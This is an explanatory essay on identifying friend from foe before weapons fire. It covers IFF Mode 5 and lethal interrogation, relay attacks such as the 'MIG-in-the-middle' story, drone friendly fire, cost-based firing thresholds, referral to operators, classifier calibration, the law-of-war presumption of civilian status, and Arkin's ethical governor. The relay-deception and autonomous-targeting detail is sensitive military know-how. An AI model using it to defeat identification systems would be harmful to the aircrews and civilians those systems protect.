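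In June 2025 the US Navy also gave BAE Systems $30 million to update its common transponder, the company announced (Seapower, *BAE Systems Awarded $30M for Identification Friend or Foe Common Transponder*, 2025). Users should receive the new hardware in 2027, according to the same announcement (ASDNews, *BAE Awarded $30M from US Navy for Identification Friend Or Foe*, 2025). In May 2026 the US Army announced through the American military's news service, DVIDS (2026), a contract to buy the APX-128, which it links to collision avoidance and encrypted communication between forces.

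None of these documents gives the share of allied aircraft that can answer a Mode 5 challenge today. Without that number, outsiders can't judge how confident a battery crew should be that an aircraft that doesn't reply isn't allied.

### The last question before firing

In Mode 5, a crew about to shoot at an aircraft can send it a special challenge called a lethal interrogation. Unclassified official documents confirm that this feature exists, though writers often describe it as only reported. *Mark XIIA IFF*, a report by the testing office DOT&E, describes it as a final attempt to get a valid reply before a weapon is released. The aircraft's transponder answers even if it is on standby.

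The lethal interrogation solves a problem pilots have had since 1944. A pilot near the enemy wants to keep his transponder silent, but that makes him look like an enemy to his own side. With the lethal interrogation, he can stay silent until a friendly weapon is about to fire on him. RTX, Raytheon's parent company, likewise says that aircraft under radio silence can respond. An enemy who could send valid lethal interrogations could find silent aircraft, which is another reason for the transponder to authenticate interrogations.

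The lethal interrogation can't get a reply from equipment that is broken, has no power or holds the wrong key, or from an aircraft without a Mode 5 transponder. In the invented evening above, suppose that 3 of the 4 silent friends were on standby. They now answer, which may well save their lives. That leaves 1 friend, 18 civilians and 2 enemies silent, so the proportion of enemies rises only from 8 to about 10 per cent, and airline passengers gain almost no protection. In the all-out war, the proportion rises from 83 to 95 per cent.

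The standard included lethal interrogation, but DOT&E reported for fiscal year 2014 that both Patriot and Aegis needed to improve their ability to use it fully. The services planned software improvements, and full capability across the forces was due in fiscal 2020. The public documents don't show how well lethal interrogation works on either system now.

A last challenge, like any other retry, only delays the default that applies when identity cannot be confirmed. If no reply comes, the crew has a few seconds less to act.

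### Between friend and hostile

Air-defence crews have several labels for aircraft they can't identify. In NATO practice, a new track starts as "pending" until someone evaluates it. If the evaluation doesn't identify the track, it becomes "unknown". An "assumed friend" is probably friendly, judging by its behaviour, characteristics or origin, and a "suspect" is potentially hostile on the same kinds of evidence. The "neutral" label suits an airliner on its published route.

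If an aircraft appears 60 kilometres from a battery and doesn't answer the IFF challenge, the crew labels it unknown. If it then turns onto a route reserved for returning friendly aircraft, at the right height and speed, they may change the label to assumed friend. If it leaves that route and dives towards the battery, they may change it to suspect. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second takes four minutes to cover the 60 kilometres, which gives the crew reasonable time to gather more evidence, but a missile flying four times as fast would arrive in one minute.

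The orders that control a battery's fire determine what its crew may do about an aircraft labelled unknown. Under "weapons tight", the crew may fire only at aircraft that they have identified as hostile, so they may not fire at an unknown aircraft just because it doesn't reply. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything that they haven't identified as friendly, including that aircraft. A commander can thus switch a battery from fail-safe to fail-deadly towards unknown aircraft without altering its equipment. Software that automatically labelled aircraft hostile when they didn't reply would have much the same effect, and it would be harder to notice.

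Crews use several other sources of evidence to move a track out of the unknown category, and each has its own weakness.

Flight corridors are the simplest way to identify friendly aircraft. Commanders tell pilots which route, height and speed to use on the way home, and tell the batteries to expect them. This needs no equipment on the aircraft, but a pilot with a damaged engine may not be able to hold the assigned height, and an enemy can follow a friendly aircraft down the corridor.

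Link 16, a military radio network, lets aircraft, ships and batteries share their own positions and the identities of the tracks they hold. If one ship has received a valid answer from an aircraft, a battery behind a hill can learn of it. In the 2013 exercise, however, some command systems couldn't pass Mode 5 identities directly over Link 16, because the services had adopted different versions of the message standard. One crew could know that an aircraft was friendly while another still had the same aircraft listed as unknown. An aircraft missing from the network may also be friendly, like one that doesn't answer IFF, because its radio may have failed.

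Identifying an aircraft by its radar signature doesn't require its cooperation. The spinning blades of a jet engine leave a pattern in the radar echo, and software can sometimes match it to an engine type. This is one of the few methods that can provide positive evidence of an enemy, which IFF can't do. But it depends on the angle of view, and it identifies the type of aircraft rather than its owner. Russia and Ukraine both fly the Su-27, so even a perfect match wouldn't tell a crew there whose aircraft it was.

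### Relayed and copied answers

A valid answer proves that somebody nearby has the key, but it doesn't by itself prove that the approaching aircraft has it. Anderson illustrates this with a story he calls the "MIG-in-the-middle".

In the late 1980s South Africa was fighting Angolan forces and their Cuban allies in northern Namibia and southern Angola. As a South African air force officer told it to Anderson, several Cuban-flown MiGs waited in southern Angola until South African bombers were attacking a target there, then flew openly towards the South African air defences. When the defences sent IFF challenges, the MiGs relayed them to Angolan batteries, which transmitted them to one of the bombers. The bomber answered correctly, and the batteries and MiGs relayed its answers to the defences, which let the MiGs through. The MiGs bombed a South African camp and killed a number of conscripts.

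Anderson reports that after he published the story, a former officer in South Africa's communications security agency told him that the country's IFF didn't yet use cryptography at the time, and that crews always switched it off over enemy territory. If so, the trick can't have happened as described. Others told Anderson that similar deceptions had mattered in Korea, Vietnam and the Middle East. The story is second-hand and disputed, so it is poor evidence about the raid. But the weakness it illustrates is real, and thieves have used it to steal cars by relaying the signal from a key inside the owner's house.

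An enemy aircraft might also relay a fighter's challenge to the fighter's own wingman and send back the wingman's reply. One remedy is to include the replying aircraft's identity in the encrypted reply, which shows that it came from the wingman. In a replay attack, an enemy records a valid transmission and sends it again later. Codes that change quickly make this much harder.

Timing and direction help against relays. A radio signal covers 300 metres in a microsecond, so a detour that adds 30 kilometres to the round trip delays the answer by 100 microseconds. The aircraft would then seem to be 15 kilometres farther away than the radar shows, and the interrogator could reject the answer. Anderson's own example has a much looser limit, in which an answer that arrives within 20 milliseconds proves only that someone with the key is within about 2,000 miles.

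Successful deception produces a false negative, because the defenders treat an attacker as a friend. Most remedies make the test stricter, but a stricter test can also reject more real friends, such as a pilot whose clock has drifted. How strict designers should make it depends on what the defenders do with those who fail. If they label the aircraft unknown and keep watching it, strictness does little harm, but under weapons free it could get friendly aircrew killed.

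### Small drones and soldiers on the ground

IFF was developed for aircraft that are expensive, fairly few in number and able to carry a heavy transponder. Small drones are cheap and numerous, and they can't carry much weight. A transponder can cost more than the drone, and the enemy could recover the cryptographic keys from any drone that crashes behind its lines.

Ukrainian troops have therefore been shooting down their own drones. Topky's *Šokujúce priznanie ukrajinských vojakov*, a Slovak news report that draws on Business Insider, quotes Nikita Rozhkov of the Ukrainian manufacturer Frontline Robotics, who counts friendly fire and friendly jamming among the main causes of lost equipment at the front. He suggests it may be safer just to shoot down anything that looks like a drone and is less than a hundred metres away. Nobody has published a figure for Ukraine's drone losses from friendly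 fire.

Rozhkov's rule is fail-deadly, which seems sensible for drones. A drone at 20 metres a second covers the last hundred metres in five seconds, and a mistake usually destroys a cheap machine rather than killing someone. The same rule would be terrible for helicopters. Soldiers who get used to firing at anything they can't identify in the air may do the same to an aircraft with people in it.

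So far, Ukraine has mostly tried to prevent these losses by telling people about friendly drones in advance. Drone operators warn neighbouring units, and the defence ministry's Delta system combines data from drones, satellites and other sensors on a shared map. *Ukraine seeks god mode with new control app for drone war* (Livingstone, February 2026) describes Mission Control, a new app for drone operations that also feeds into a scheme awarding units points for verified kills. A good record of who is flying where could prevent some losses, but only if the information reaches soldiers in trenches before the drone arrives, and they probably won't be looking at a screen.

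NATO is also supplying interrogators, the devices that send the challenge, to smaller units. In January 2026 the Turkish company ASELSAN announced a three-year agreement to supply them for teams with shoulder-fired missiles, according to Army Recognition's *NATO Awards ASELSAN Contract to Add Friend-or-Foe Identification to Shoulder-Fired Air Defenses*. These teams often have only seconds to decide whether to fire. The portable interrogator can send challenges in Mode 5 and in older unencrypted modes, because allied aircraft don't all have the same equipment. It should protect friendly helicopters and larger drones with transponders, but a small friendly drone without one still cannot reply.

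The most developed idea for identifying ground forces is to reverse the usual direction of IFF, so that an aircraft interrogates and a vehicle or unit below replies. NATO has a technical standard for this "reverse IFF" using the Mode 5 signal, and the Italian regulation of 2025 lists both Mode 5 Reverse and air-to-surface identification. The regulation's test table covers whether the air-to-surface function interferes with ordinary Mode 5, which gives little indication of how well it would protect troops. There is little public evidence that ordinary soldiers carry such equipment.

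A radio tag would have helped the soldier on the track if its battery worked and it had received the midnight key. But the enemy could have detected its signal or taken the tag from a dead soldier. The shepherd would have had no tag, so a gun that relied on tags would have been no less likely to fire on him.

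## How sure is sure enough to fire

Evidence from passwords, transponders and radio tags can be wrong, so a weapon can at best estimate the probability that the man on the track is an attacker. A designer or commander has to decide how high that probability must be before the gun may fire, and the answer depends on how bad it would be to shoot the wrong person or to let an attacker through.

### The firing threshold

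Let p be the probability that the man is hostile, F the cost of shooting someone who isn't, and M the cost of letting an attacker through. If the gun fires, it makes a mistake only if he is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If it holds fire, it makes a mistake only if he is an attacker, so the expected cost is p × M. Firing is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M, which rearranges to:

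p > F / (F + M)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half. It rises towards 1 as the harm of shooting a friend (F) grows, and falls towards 0 as the harm of letting an attacker in (M) grows. Only the ratio between F and M matters, so whoever sets the threshold doesn't have to put an absolute value on a life, but does have to decide how many friendly deaths would be as bad as one attacker inside the post.

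The formula assumes that every shot stops its target and that every attacker the gun does not fire on gets through. The second assumption is often false. If F and M are equal but an alarm lets the guards stop half of the attackers the gun does not fire on, M should be halved, which raises the threshold from one half to two-thirds.

Suppose that 1,000 people come up the track and 5 of them are attackers. Friends, meaning everyone harmless, fail the challenge 2 per cent of the time, and attackers fail it 98 per cent of the time. These figures are invented. On average, 19.9 of the 995 friends and 4.9 of the 5 attackers fail. The probability that someone who fails is an attacker is therefore 4.9 / 24.8, or about 0.20.

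This challenge could fairly be called 98 per cent accurate, yet four in five of the people who fail it are friends. This is again because of the base rate, the share of attackers among everyone who arrives, which here is only 1 in 200.

Whether the gun should fire at someone who has failed depends on the costs:

| Costs | Threshold | Expected cost of holding | Expected cost of firing | Decision |
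|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = 10, M = 1 | 0.91 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | Hold |
| F = 1, M = 10 | 0.09 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | Fire |

With the values in the bottom row, the gun shoots about 20 friends for every 5 attackers it stops. This follows from setting M at ten times F, which treats one attacker getting in as being as bad as ten friends dying. That might be true of a man carrying a bomb into a full barracks, but it is hard to believe of one rifleman approaching an alert garrison. A commander who finds the result appalling has probably set M higher than he believes it should be.

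The base rate matters as much as the harm each kind of error would cause. With a threshold of 0.91, one failed challenge would justify firing only if at least 170 of the 1,000 arrivals were attackers. With a threshold of 0.09, slightly more than 2 would be enough. A remote post that sees a handful of attackers a year can't estimate its base rate precisely enough to tell 3 in 1,000 from 1 in 1,000, yet with the lower threshold a failed challenge would justify firing at the first rate and not at the second. Further failed challenges can raise the probability that an arrival is an attacker, but by less if friends keep failing for the same reason.

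### When to refer the case

The formula offers only two choices, but most real systems could also refer the case to an operator. In 1970 the computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out when a recognition system should decline to decide. Let c be the loss from referring the case, including the delay, the use of the operator's attention and the chance that the operator gets it wrong. The system should refer the case whenever c is smaller than the expected loss from the better automatic choice. In the table, that means referring if c is below 0.2 in the top row or below 0.8 in the bottom one.

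*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for the simple case where both mistakes carry a penalty of 1, which is to refer whenever p lies between c and 1 − c. If c is 0.2, establishing that p is above 0.8 is enough to classify someone as hostile, whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. A weapon therefore doesn't need an exact probability as long as it can establish which side of the threshold p is on.

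When one error is worse than the other, the system should refer whenever p lies between c/M and 1 − c/F. In the bottom row, F is 1 and M is 10. If c is 0.1, the gun refers every case between 0.01 and 0.90 and fires without asking only above 0.90. An operator who can answer quickly and well thus raises the threshold for firing without asking from 0.09 to 0.90, even for a commander who fears missing an attacker far more than shooting a friend. If c rises above about 0.91, referral is never worthwhile and the threshold returns to 0.09.

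The penalty for asking also differs between cases, so *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives each case its own value of c. Asking about a man on foot takes a few seconds, but asking about a missile might use up all the time left to shoot it down. A single penalty for both would be badly wrong for at least one of them.

An operator can also handle only a limited number of cases. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a model by Pietraszek that minimises the loss from errors while keeping the share of referred cases below a limit. Such a limit would suit a guard watching several turrets, but during a large attack the gun would have to start deciding cases without the guard, when its mistakes were most likely.

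Chow's rule is optimal only if the system knows the true probabilities, and the 2018 paper calls knowing them impossible in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs poorly when the probability estimates contain significant errors. As a remedy, they proposed a separate threshold for each class. For a weapon, most of the difficulty is getting a trustworthy p for the formula.

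### Why a confidence score is not this probability

Recognition software usually attaches a score to its answer, such as "person with rifle, 0.95". This score can be used as p only if the software is well calibrated. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) gives the example that about 60 per cent of answers given with 0.6 confidence should be correct. To measure calibration, researchers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence, compare the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers, and average the gaps. The result is called the expected calibration error.

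The most relevant public measurements come from MSTAR, a collection of radar images of military vehicles from the 1990s. *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) used 3,671 of these images to compare ways of correcting a model's confidence. Two established corrections, isotonic regression and a method called BBQ, helped little or made the confidence scores worse. Viewing angle, background and clutter can also make confidence less accurate, according to the paper. An army can't assume that a standard correction will fix the problem, especially if it has few images of the place where the weapon will be used.

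Bad weather can make a model dangerously over-confident. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) tested models that label each pixel in paired optical and radar images, which is a different task from picking targets. One older model, DCSA-Net, was mostly under-confident, with an expected calibration error of 0.0745, or about seven percentage points. Another, MCANet, often gave high confidence to wrong answers. In cloudy areas, some of the strongest models were consistently over-confident, though the confidence of the paper's own model stayed close to its accuracy. An average over clear and cloudy areas can hide this problem. A weapon whose confidence stays high as its view gets worse won't refer the cases that most need human review.

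Developers of civilian systems now test for such conditions. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) measured the calibration of software that locates objects in three dimensions, with separate results for snow, changed brightness and missing sensor data at three levels of severity. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026), a new training method had a lower calibration error than most of its rivals on photographs that testers had degraded by increasing amounts. These results are encouraging, but an enemy can choose a kind of interference that nobody tested. *Target-Agnostic Calibration* notes that corrections designed around known conditions are of limited use when the change is unknown. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of radar target recognition, lists unseen imaging conditions and electronic jamming among the things a good system should handle. No manufacturer of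 a sentry gun appears to have published calibration figures.

A classifier that is perfectly calibrated in the laboratory can give wrong probabilities at the post, because the base rate of attackers is different there. Suppose that engineers train it on pictures of 500 attackers and 500 friends, and that 98 per cent of attackers and 2 per cent of friends show a certain pattern. In the training set, someone who shows the pattern has a 0.98 probability of being an attacker, which the software correctly reports. At the post, where 5 in 1,000 arrivals are attackers, that probability is only 0.20. A gun with a threshold of 0.91 would fire if it used the laboratory figure and hold if it used the correct one.

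The correction is simple if the local base rate is known. If 5 in 1,000 arrivals are attackers, the odds that an arrival is an attacker are 5 to 995, and multiplying by 49 gives 245 to 995, or about 1 to 4. But the base rate is the number least likely to be known at the post, and it can change overnight when an offensive starts or refugees begin to move.

The software may also correctly detect that a man is carrying a rifle without establishing that he is an enemy. A friendly soldier who has yesterday's password would be carrying one too.

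### What the law counts as doubt

Under the cost rule, a commander who feared attackers enough could fire at a probability of 0.20. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 law-of-war treaty that more than 170 states have joined but the United States has not, treats doubt differently. Under Article 50(1), a person who might be a civilian "shall be considered to be a civilian" if there is doubt. Under Article 52(3), an attacker who is unsure whether the enemy is using a house, a school, a place of worship or another normally civilian object for military action must presume that it isn't.

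Few military lawyers read the treaty as forbidding an attack whenever there is any doubt. On that reading, the threshold would be 1 and no sentry gun could ever fire. The rule is meant to protect civilians, not an army's own soldiers, so it protects the returning soldier only as long as the gun can't tell him from a civilian.

Article 41 protects people who are surrendering, or whose wounds have left them unable to defend themselves, provided that they commit no hostile act and don't try to escape. Since this protection extends to enemy soldiers, the p in the formula has to be the probability that a person is a lawful target at that moment. A classifier trained to recognise enemy uniforms estimates only whether he is wearing one, and it could be most confident about a deserter walking up with his hands in the air. The article also covers anyone the attacker should have recognised as out of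 the fight, so a commander probably can't excuse a shooting by saying that his gun couldn't recognise raised hands.

In July 2023, the United States changed its position on how to treat people and objects when it is unclear whether they are lawful targets. *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024) compares the old and new texts of the Pentagon's legal handbook. The 2015 edition stated that "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects". The Department of Defense argued that a presumption could demand more certainty than is possible in war, and could encourage defenders to mix with civilians. The 2023 edition requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives, the legal term for lawful targets.

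The new text still allows an attack when commanders "have some doubt". They must decide in good faith, take feasible precautions to verify the target and try to reduce the risk to civilians. They need "an honest and genuine belief" that the target is a military objective, though the law sets no fixed standard of proof. Speculation isn't enough, and the Manual gives the example of a man of military age about whom nothing else is known. A sentry gun that has detected only heat and motion has roughly that much information.

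The Pentagon's list of precautions includes messages meant to draw a reaction, such as orders to a ship to stop or directions from an intercepting aircraft. A spoken challenge from a sentry gun would easily qualify. The list includes no guidance on how much a commander may conclude from a lack of response.

*2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series of posts on Articles of War, a law blog at West Point, the US Army's academy, presents lawyers' arguments about the change. Most of the lawyers accept that an attack can be lawful despite some doubt, but they disagree about how much. Armies have described the limit in words, without giving a number. American rules for Iraq required "reasonable certainty", American counterterrorism strikes required "near certainty", and Britain applies the civilian rule only when the doubt is "substantial".

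Schmitt, a law professor who supports the revision, considers it a mistake to look for a single threshold. He thinks an attacker may accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable, and less when a mistake would do more harm. The cost rule has the same trade-off, since a larger M lowers the threshold and a larger F raises it. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019), Schmitt and Schauss expressed the trade-off in formulae, but they warned that treating these as mechanical calculations would "badly distort" what they meant.

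The cost rule sets no minimum probability for firing, but the law seems to. In 2016 Schmitt and two colleagues urged the Pentagon to recognise a presumption of civilian status at least where most of the evidence points that way, or where the officer isn't "fairly confident" that the person is a lawful target. If the friends on the track were civilians, a failed challenge that leaves p at 0.20 would meet both conditions for the presumption. The Manual's "honest and genuine belief" standard leads to the same result. A commander who has done the arithmetic knows that four in five of the people who fail the challenge are harmless, and it is hard to see how he could honestly believe that the next one is an attacker, however much he fears attackers. This is an inference from the wording, and someone defending the shot could appeal to Schmitt's sliding scale.

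Nasu and Watts, who oppose the revision, think the word "presumption" is a mistake. They point out that the treaty's drafters deliberately replaced "presumed" with "considered" in the article on persons, partly to make it easier for soldiers to understand. As they read the treaty, the rule applies only when a soldier has doubts, whereas the Pentagon now tells him to start by assuming that everyone is protected. They fear this will make soldiers hesitate. They also ask whether the presumption would stop a soldier from aiming, measuring the range or releasing a safety catch. The question matters for an armed robot because aiming the gun at a stranger during the challenge saves time if he turns out to be an attacker, but may frighten him into running.

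Dunlap (2023), in *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters*, argues that the change could endanger both groups. Corn, a former army intelligence officer, objects more precisely that a presumption means little until somebody says how much information it takes to overcome it. Jurors would face the same problem if a judge told them to presume innocence but never mentioned reasonable doubt. He also notes that the Manual seems to use both "good faith", which describes an honest state of mind, and "reasonable", which is a standard that others can check.

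Corn's distinction matters even more for a machine, which has no state of mind. Trumbull (2025), in Articles of War's *Future of Warfare and Law Series*, states that these legal duties apply to humans, who can't delegate them to machines. The commander who switches the weapon on would then have to hold the honest belief, and it would have to cover the people and vehicles the weapon is likely to meet.

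Trumbull imagines a drone that identifies enemy armoured vehicles with 99 per cent accuracy but mistakes one school bus in ten for one. He suggests flying it only at night, when the buses are unlikely to carry children, and keeping it 500 feet away from schools, where the buses park. These restrictions change the quantities used in the firing rule. Suppose the drone would meet 10 armoured vehicles and 40 buses on an ordinary day. It would attack about 10 vehicles and 4 buses, so nearly 30 per cent of its attacks would be mistakes. If the restrictions reduced the number of buses it met to one, about 1 per cent of its attacks would be mistakes, with the same software. Empty buses also lower F. A sentry gun on a footpath has fewer such options because it can't move away from the people who use the path.

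It is uncertain how much the 2023 wording affects American practice today. The rule depends on good faith and professional judgment, so its strength depends on the people who train commanders to apply it. Modirzadeh (2025) describes a movement among military lawyers preparing for large-scale war, who want to read the law more narrowly so that it doesn't put unsustainable limits on commanders. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and abolished teams whose job was to limit harm to civilians.

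### Incoming missiles

The case for firing despite doubt is much stronger against missiles, which have nobody on board for the rule about persons to protect. The doubt that matters is whether the radar track is a missile or an aircraft with people in it, and how the object flies is often good evidence. An airliner has no reason to fly a few metres above the sea straight towards a warship, so only a tiny share of harmless aircraft look like a sea-skimming missile.

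Referring the decision to an operator also takes time. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 15 kilometres in 50 seconds. If the operator needs 20 seconds to decide, the missile gets 6 kilometres closer, and the crew may not have time for a second shot if the first one misses.

The threshold depends heavily on what else the track could be. Suppose the missile would kill 30 sailors on average, and the track could instead be an airliner carrying 150 people. Counting only lives, the threshold is 150 / 180, or 0.83. If the only innocent explanations are a flock of birds or an empty decoy, F is little more than the price of the ammunition and the threshold is close to zero. The same ship should therefore have a much lower threshold for firing automatically in an empty ocean than beneath a busy air route.

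According to guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross that Schmitt quotes, the certainty the law requires depends partly on the urgency of the situation and the likely harm to the attacker's own forces. Nasu and Watts cite Boothby, a military lawyer, who thinks an object's "dubious character" may be enough to justify attacking it when the danger is a surprise attack.

Even so, being in danger affects only M. It is a reason to accept a lower probability, but it doesn't make the track more likely to be a missile. A frightened crew can easily count their fear twice, once as a reason to accept weaker evidence and again as evidence.

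The self-defence argument is also weaker when the weapon has no crew. A crew defends its own lives, but an unattended robot that holds its fire may lose only itself, in which case M is the price of the robot.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed his system to treat the robot as expendable. The robot may defend soldiers under attack, but nobody can justify a civilian's death by claiming the robot was defending itself. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reports that Arkin proposed the project to the US Army Research Office in 2006. One part of it, the "ethical governor", is software that sits between the robot's decision to shoot and its weapons. Arkin named it after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast.

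Before a mission, people set a certainty threshold for each class of target. The perception software then gives each possible target a class, such as combatant, and a certainty. If the certainty is below the threshold, the robot is not allowed to engage, though it can manoeuvre or look again to get better evidence.

The governor then checks a target that passes against two sets of rules. It starts with the prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and the mission's orders, and a single violation blocks the shot. It then looks for an obligation, a rule that requires the robot to attack this kind of target, and blocks the shot if there is none. The robot therefore won't shoot an enemy whom no order covers, even if shooting him would be lawful. Changing the stored laws of war requires two people's permission, much like the two-key principle from computer security.

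Finally, the governor searches for a weapon and an aiming point that would destroy the target with the least harm to others. It compares the expected harm with the target's importance on a scale from 1 to 5, and if no option is acceptable, the robot doesn't fire.

Arkin's team tested a prototype governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in an area where it was allowed to attack. Its control software ordered an attack, but the governor blocked it because a cemetery counted as a protected cultural site. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a place to drop a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it allowed the attack because the rules permitted limited civilian harm. The researchers had made up the weapon data and the harm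 limits, so the trial showed that the logic ran as intended but gave no evidence about real targets.

The governor's control of the trigger comes close to the 1975 rule of basing decisions on permission. But it depends on perception software that can identify people accurately and estimate how uncertain each identification is, which Arkin's team called a major assumption. The governor would not catch a miscalibrated score. Once a target has crossed the threshold, the later steps apparently treat its identity as settled, whether the certainty was 0.92 or 0.999.

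The design is also less cautious about prohibitions than about identity. The robot needs positive evidence that a man is a combatant, but a prohibition blocks the shot only if the software detects the fact that triggers it. If the cameras miss a hospital or a soldier's wounds, the relevant protection apparently never applies. To be fail-safe towards a man trying to surrender, the governor would have to require evidence that he is still fighting. According to Communications of the ACM, it was unclear when, or whether, the Pentagon would use Arkin's system.

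## How many times to ask again

A robot can repeat a challenge when one failure is too little evidence to fire on. On the track, a single failure left the probability that the man was an attacker at only about 0.20. A second question might save a soldier who had mumbled his password, but it would also give an attacker another guess and a few more seconds to walk towards the post. Designers settle this trade-off with a retry limit, the number of failed attempts the system allows before it moves to its next step.

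### If every try is a fresh chance

Let a be the probability that a friend fails one try, and b the probability that an attacker passes one. If the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next, then over n tries:

- a friend fails every time with probability aⁿ
- an attacker gets through with probability 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ

*Evaluation Scheme to Analyze Keystroke Dynamics Methods* (2024) calculates the effect of allowing a second attempt in software that recognises people by the way they type. If a single attempt wrongly rejects 2% of genuine users and wrongly accepts 1% of impostors, a second attempt cuts wrongful rejections fiftyfold, to 0.04%, and roughly doubles wrongful acceptances, to 1.99%.

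The figures for the track are similar, since a and b are both 0.02 there. If the robot allows three tries, a friend fails all of them with probability 0.000008, or once in 125,000, so almost none of the 995 friends in every 1,000 arrivals would do so. An attacker's chance of getting through rises from 2 per cent to about 5.9 per cent. The probability that someone who failed three times is an attacker would be 0.998, above even the cautious threshold of 0.91.

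How many retries a system can safely allow depends mostly on b. When b is small, n tries give an attacker roughly n times the chance of success that one try does. FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) traces a limit of five attempts to a change in 2017. That limit adds little risk if a fingerprint reader accepts one stranger in 10,000, because five tries raise a stranger's chance to only 5 in 10,000. But five guesses at the robot's password would let through almost 10 per cent of attackers.

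When the American standards institute NIST proposed new rules for logging in, the biometric security group BIO iTC objected that 50 attempts seemed very high for a reader near the lowest acceptable accuracy. At a rate of one false match in 1,000, a stranger who makes 50 independent tries has a 4.9 per cent chance of being accepted. NIST adopted a stricter rate of one in 10,000, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*. At that rate, the stranger's chance is 0.5 per cent.

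Designers sometimes set the limit by judgment rather than calculation. *SMAUG* (2017), a scheme for unlocking phones with gestures, allows three retries after a first failure and then switches to a fallback. Its designers judged three to be few enough to discourage repeated testing and enough to forgive an honest mistake. That approach is sensible for a phone, where the fallback is merely annoying.

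### Friends who fail every time

The formula aⁿ holds only if a friend who has failed once is no more likely than any other friend to fail again. But a soldier with yesterday's password will give the same wrong word three times, a deaf man won't hear the third question any better than the first, and an aircraft with a dead transponder won't answer any challenge.

The table gives the results for 1,000 arrivals, 5 of them attackers, assuming that half of the friends' failures are persistent. One friend in 100 fails every time, and each of the others has about a 1 per cent chance of failing any given try for a passing reason, such as a gust of wind. Friends still fail a single challenge 2 per cent of the time, so challenging everyone once would not reveal that some failures are persistent.

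| Tries allowed | Attacker's chance of getting through | Friends who fail every try, if independent | Probability that a person who fails is hostile | Friends who fail every try, if half the failures persist | Probability that a person who fails is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 19.9 | 0.20 | 19.9 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 4.0% | 0.4 | 0.92 | 10.1 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 5.9% | 0.008 | 0.998 | 10.0 | 0.32 |
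| 4 | 7.8% | 0.0002 | over 0.999 | 10.0 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 18.3% | practically none | over 0.999 | 10.0 | 0.29 |

A designer who assumed that failures were independent would let the gun fire after two, because the estimated probability of hostility would be 0.92, above the threshold of 0.91. If half the failures persisted, the gun would then shoot about ten friends for every five attackers. Raising the limit to three or four would save almost none of those friends. Most of the benefit comes from the second try, which clears the people who mumbled. After that, the probability that someone still failing is hostile slowly falls, because some attackers guess correctly on each try while the deaf man keeps failing.

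Even a small share of persistent failures invalidates the calculation. Three failures justify firing at the 0.91 threshold only if fewer than about one friend in 2,100 has a persistent problem. That is about one in forty of the friends' failures.

The same thing happens, to a lesser degree, whenever some friends are more likely than others to fail. *Theoretical framework for constructing matching algorithms in biometric authentication systems* (2009) defines the false rejection rate as an average over users, each with their own rate. The share of friends who fail all n tries is the average of the nth powers of their individual rates, which is never smaller than the nth power of the average rate. For two tries, the difference equals the variance of the individual rates. In the extreme case, where 98 people in 100 never fail and 2 always do, the average rate is still 2 per cent, but the same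 2 people fail all three tries.

Independence can fail on the attackers' side too. If the 2 per cent who pass have overheard tonight's password, they pass at the first try and retries don't help the others, so the formula overstates the risk of asking again. It understates the risk if an attacker learns from his wrong answers. *Accuracy Limits as a Barrier to Biometric System Security* (2024) calculates how many attempts an impostor typically needs, but only for one who doesn't adapt, and notes that an adaptive one could refine his guesses. At 2 per cent a try, the non-adaptive attacker would need about 35 tries for an even chance, so he is not the main threat that a three-try limit has to guard against.

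### What biometric tests count

No manufacturer appears to have published repeated-challenge results for a sentry gun. The nearest evidence comes from biometric testing. *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002) distinguishes errors in a single comparison of a sample with a stored record, called false matches and false non-matches, from errors in a whole transaction, called false acceptances and false rejections. A transaction may include several attempts. If a system allows three, a genuine user is falsely rejected only if all three fail, either because the sample doesn't match or because the scanner can't capture a usable image. An impostor is falsely accepted if any of the three attempts produces a false match.

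The current international standard, from ISO/IEC (2021), also treats comparison rates separately from a verification system's reject and accept rates. A manufacturer who quotes "2 per cent" should say which it means. If 2 per cent of friends fail a single question, three questions might reduce that to nearly nothing or only to 1 per cent. If 2 per cent fail the whole three-question transaction, the figure already includes the effect of the retries. The standard doesn't cover people who deliberately try to defeat the system, so a good score under it would be little evidence of how the system would handle a determined infiltrator.

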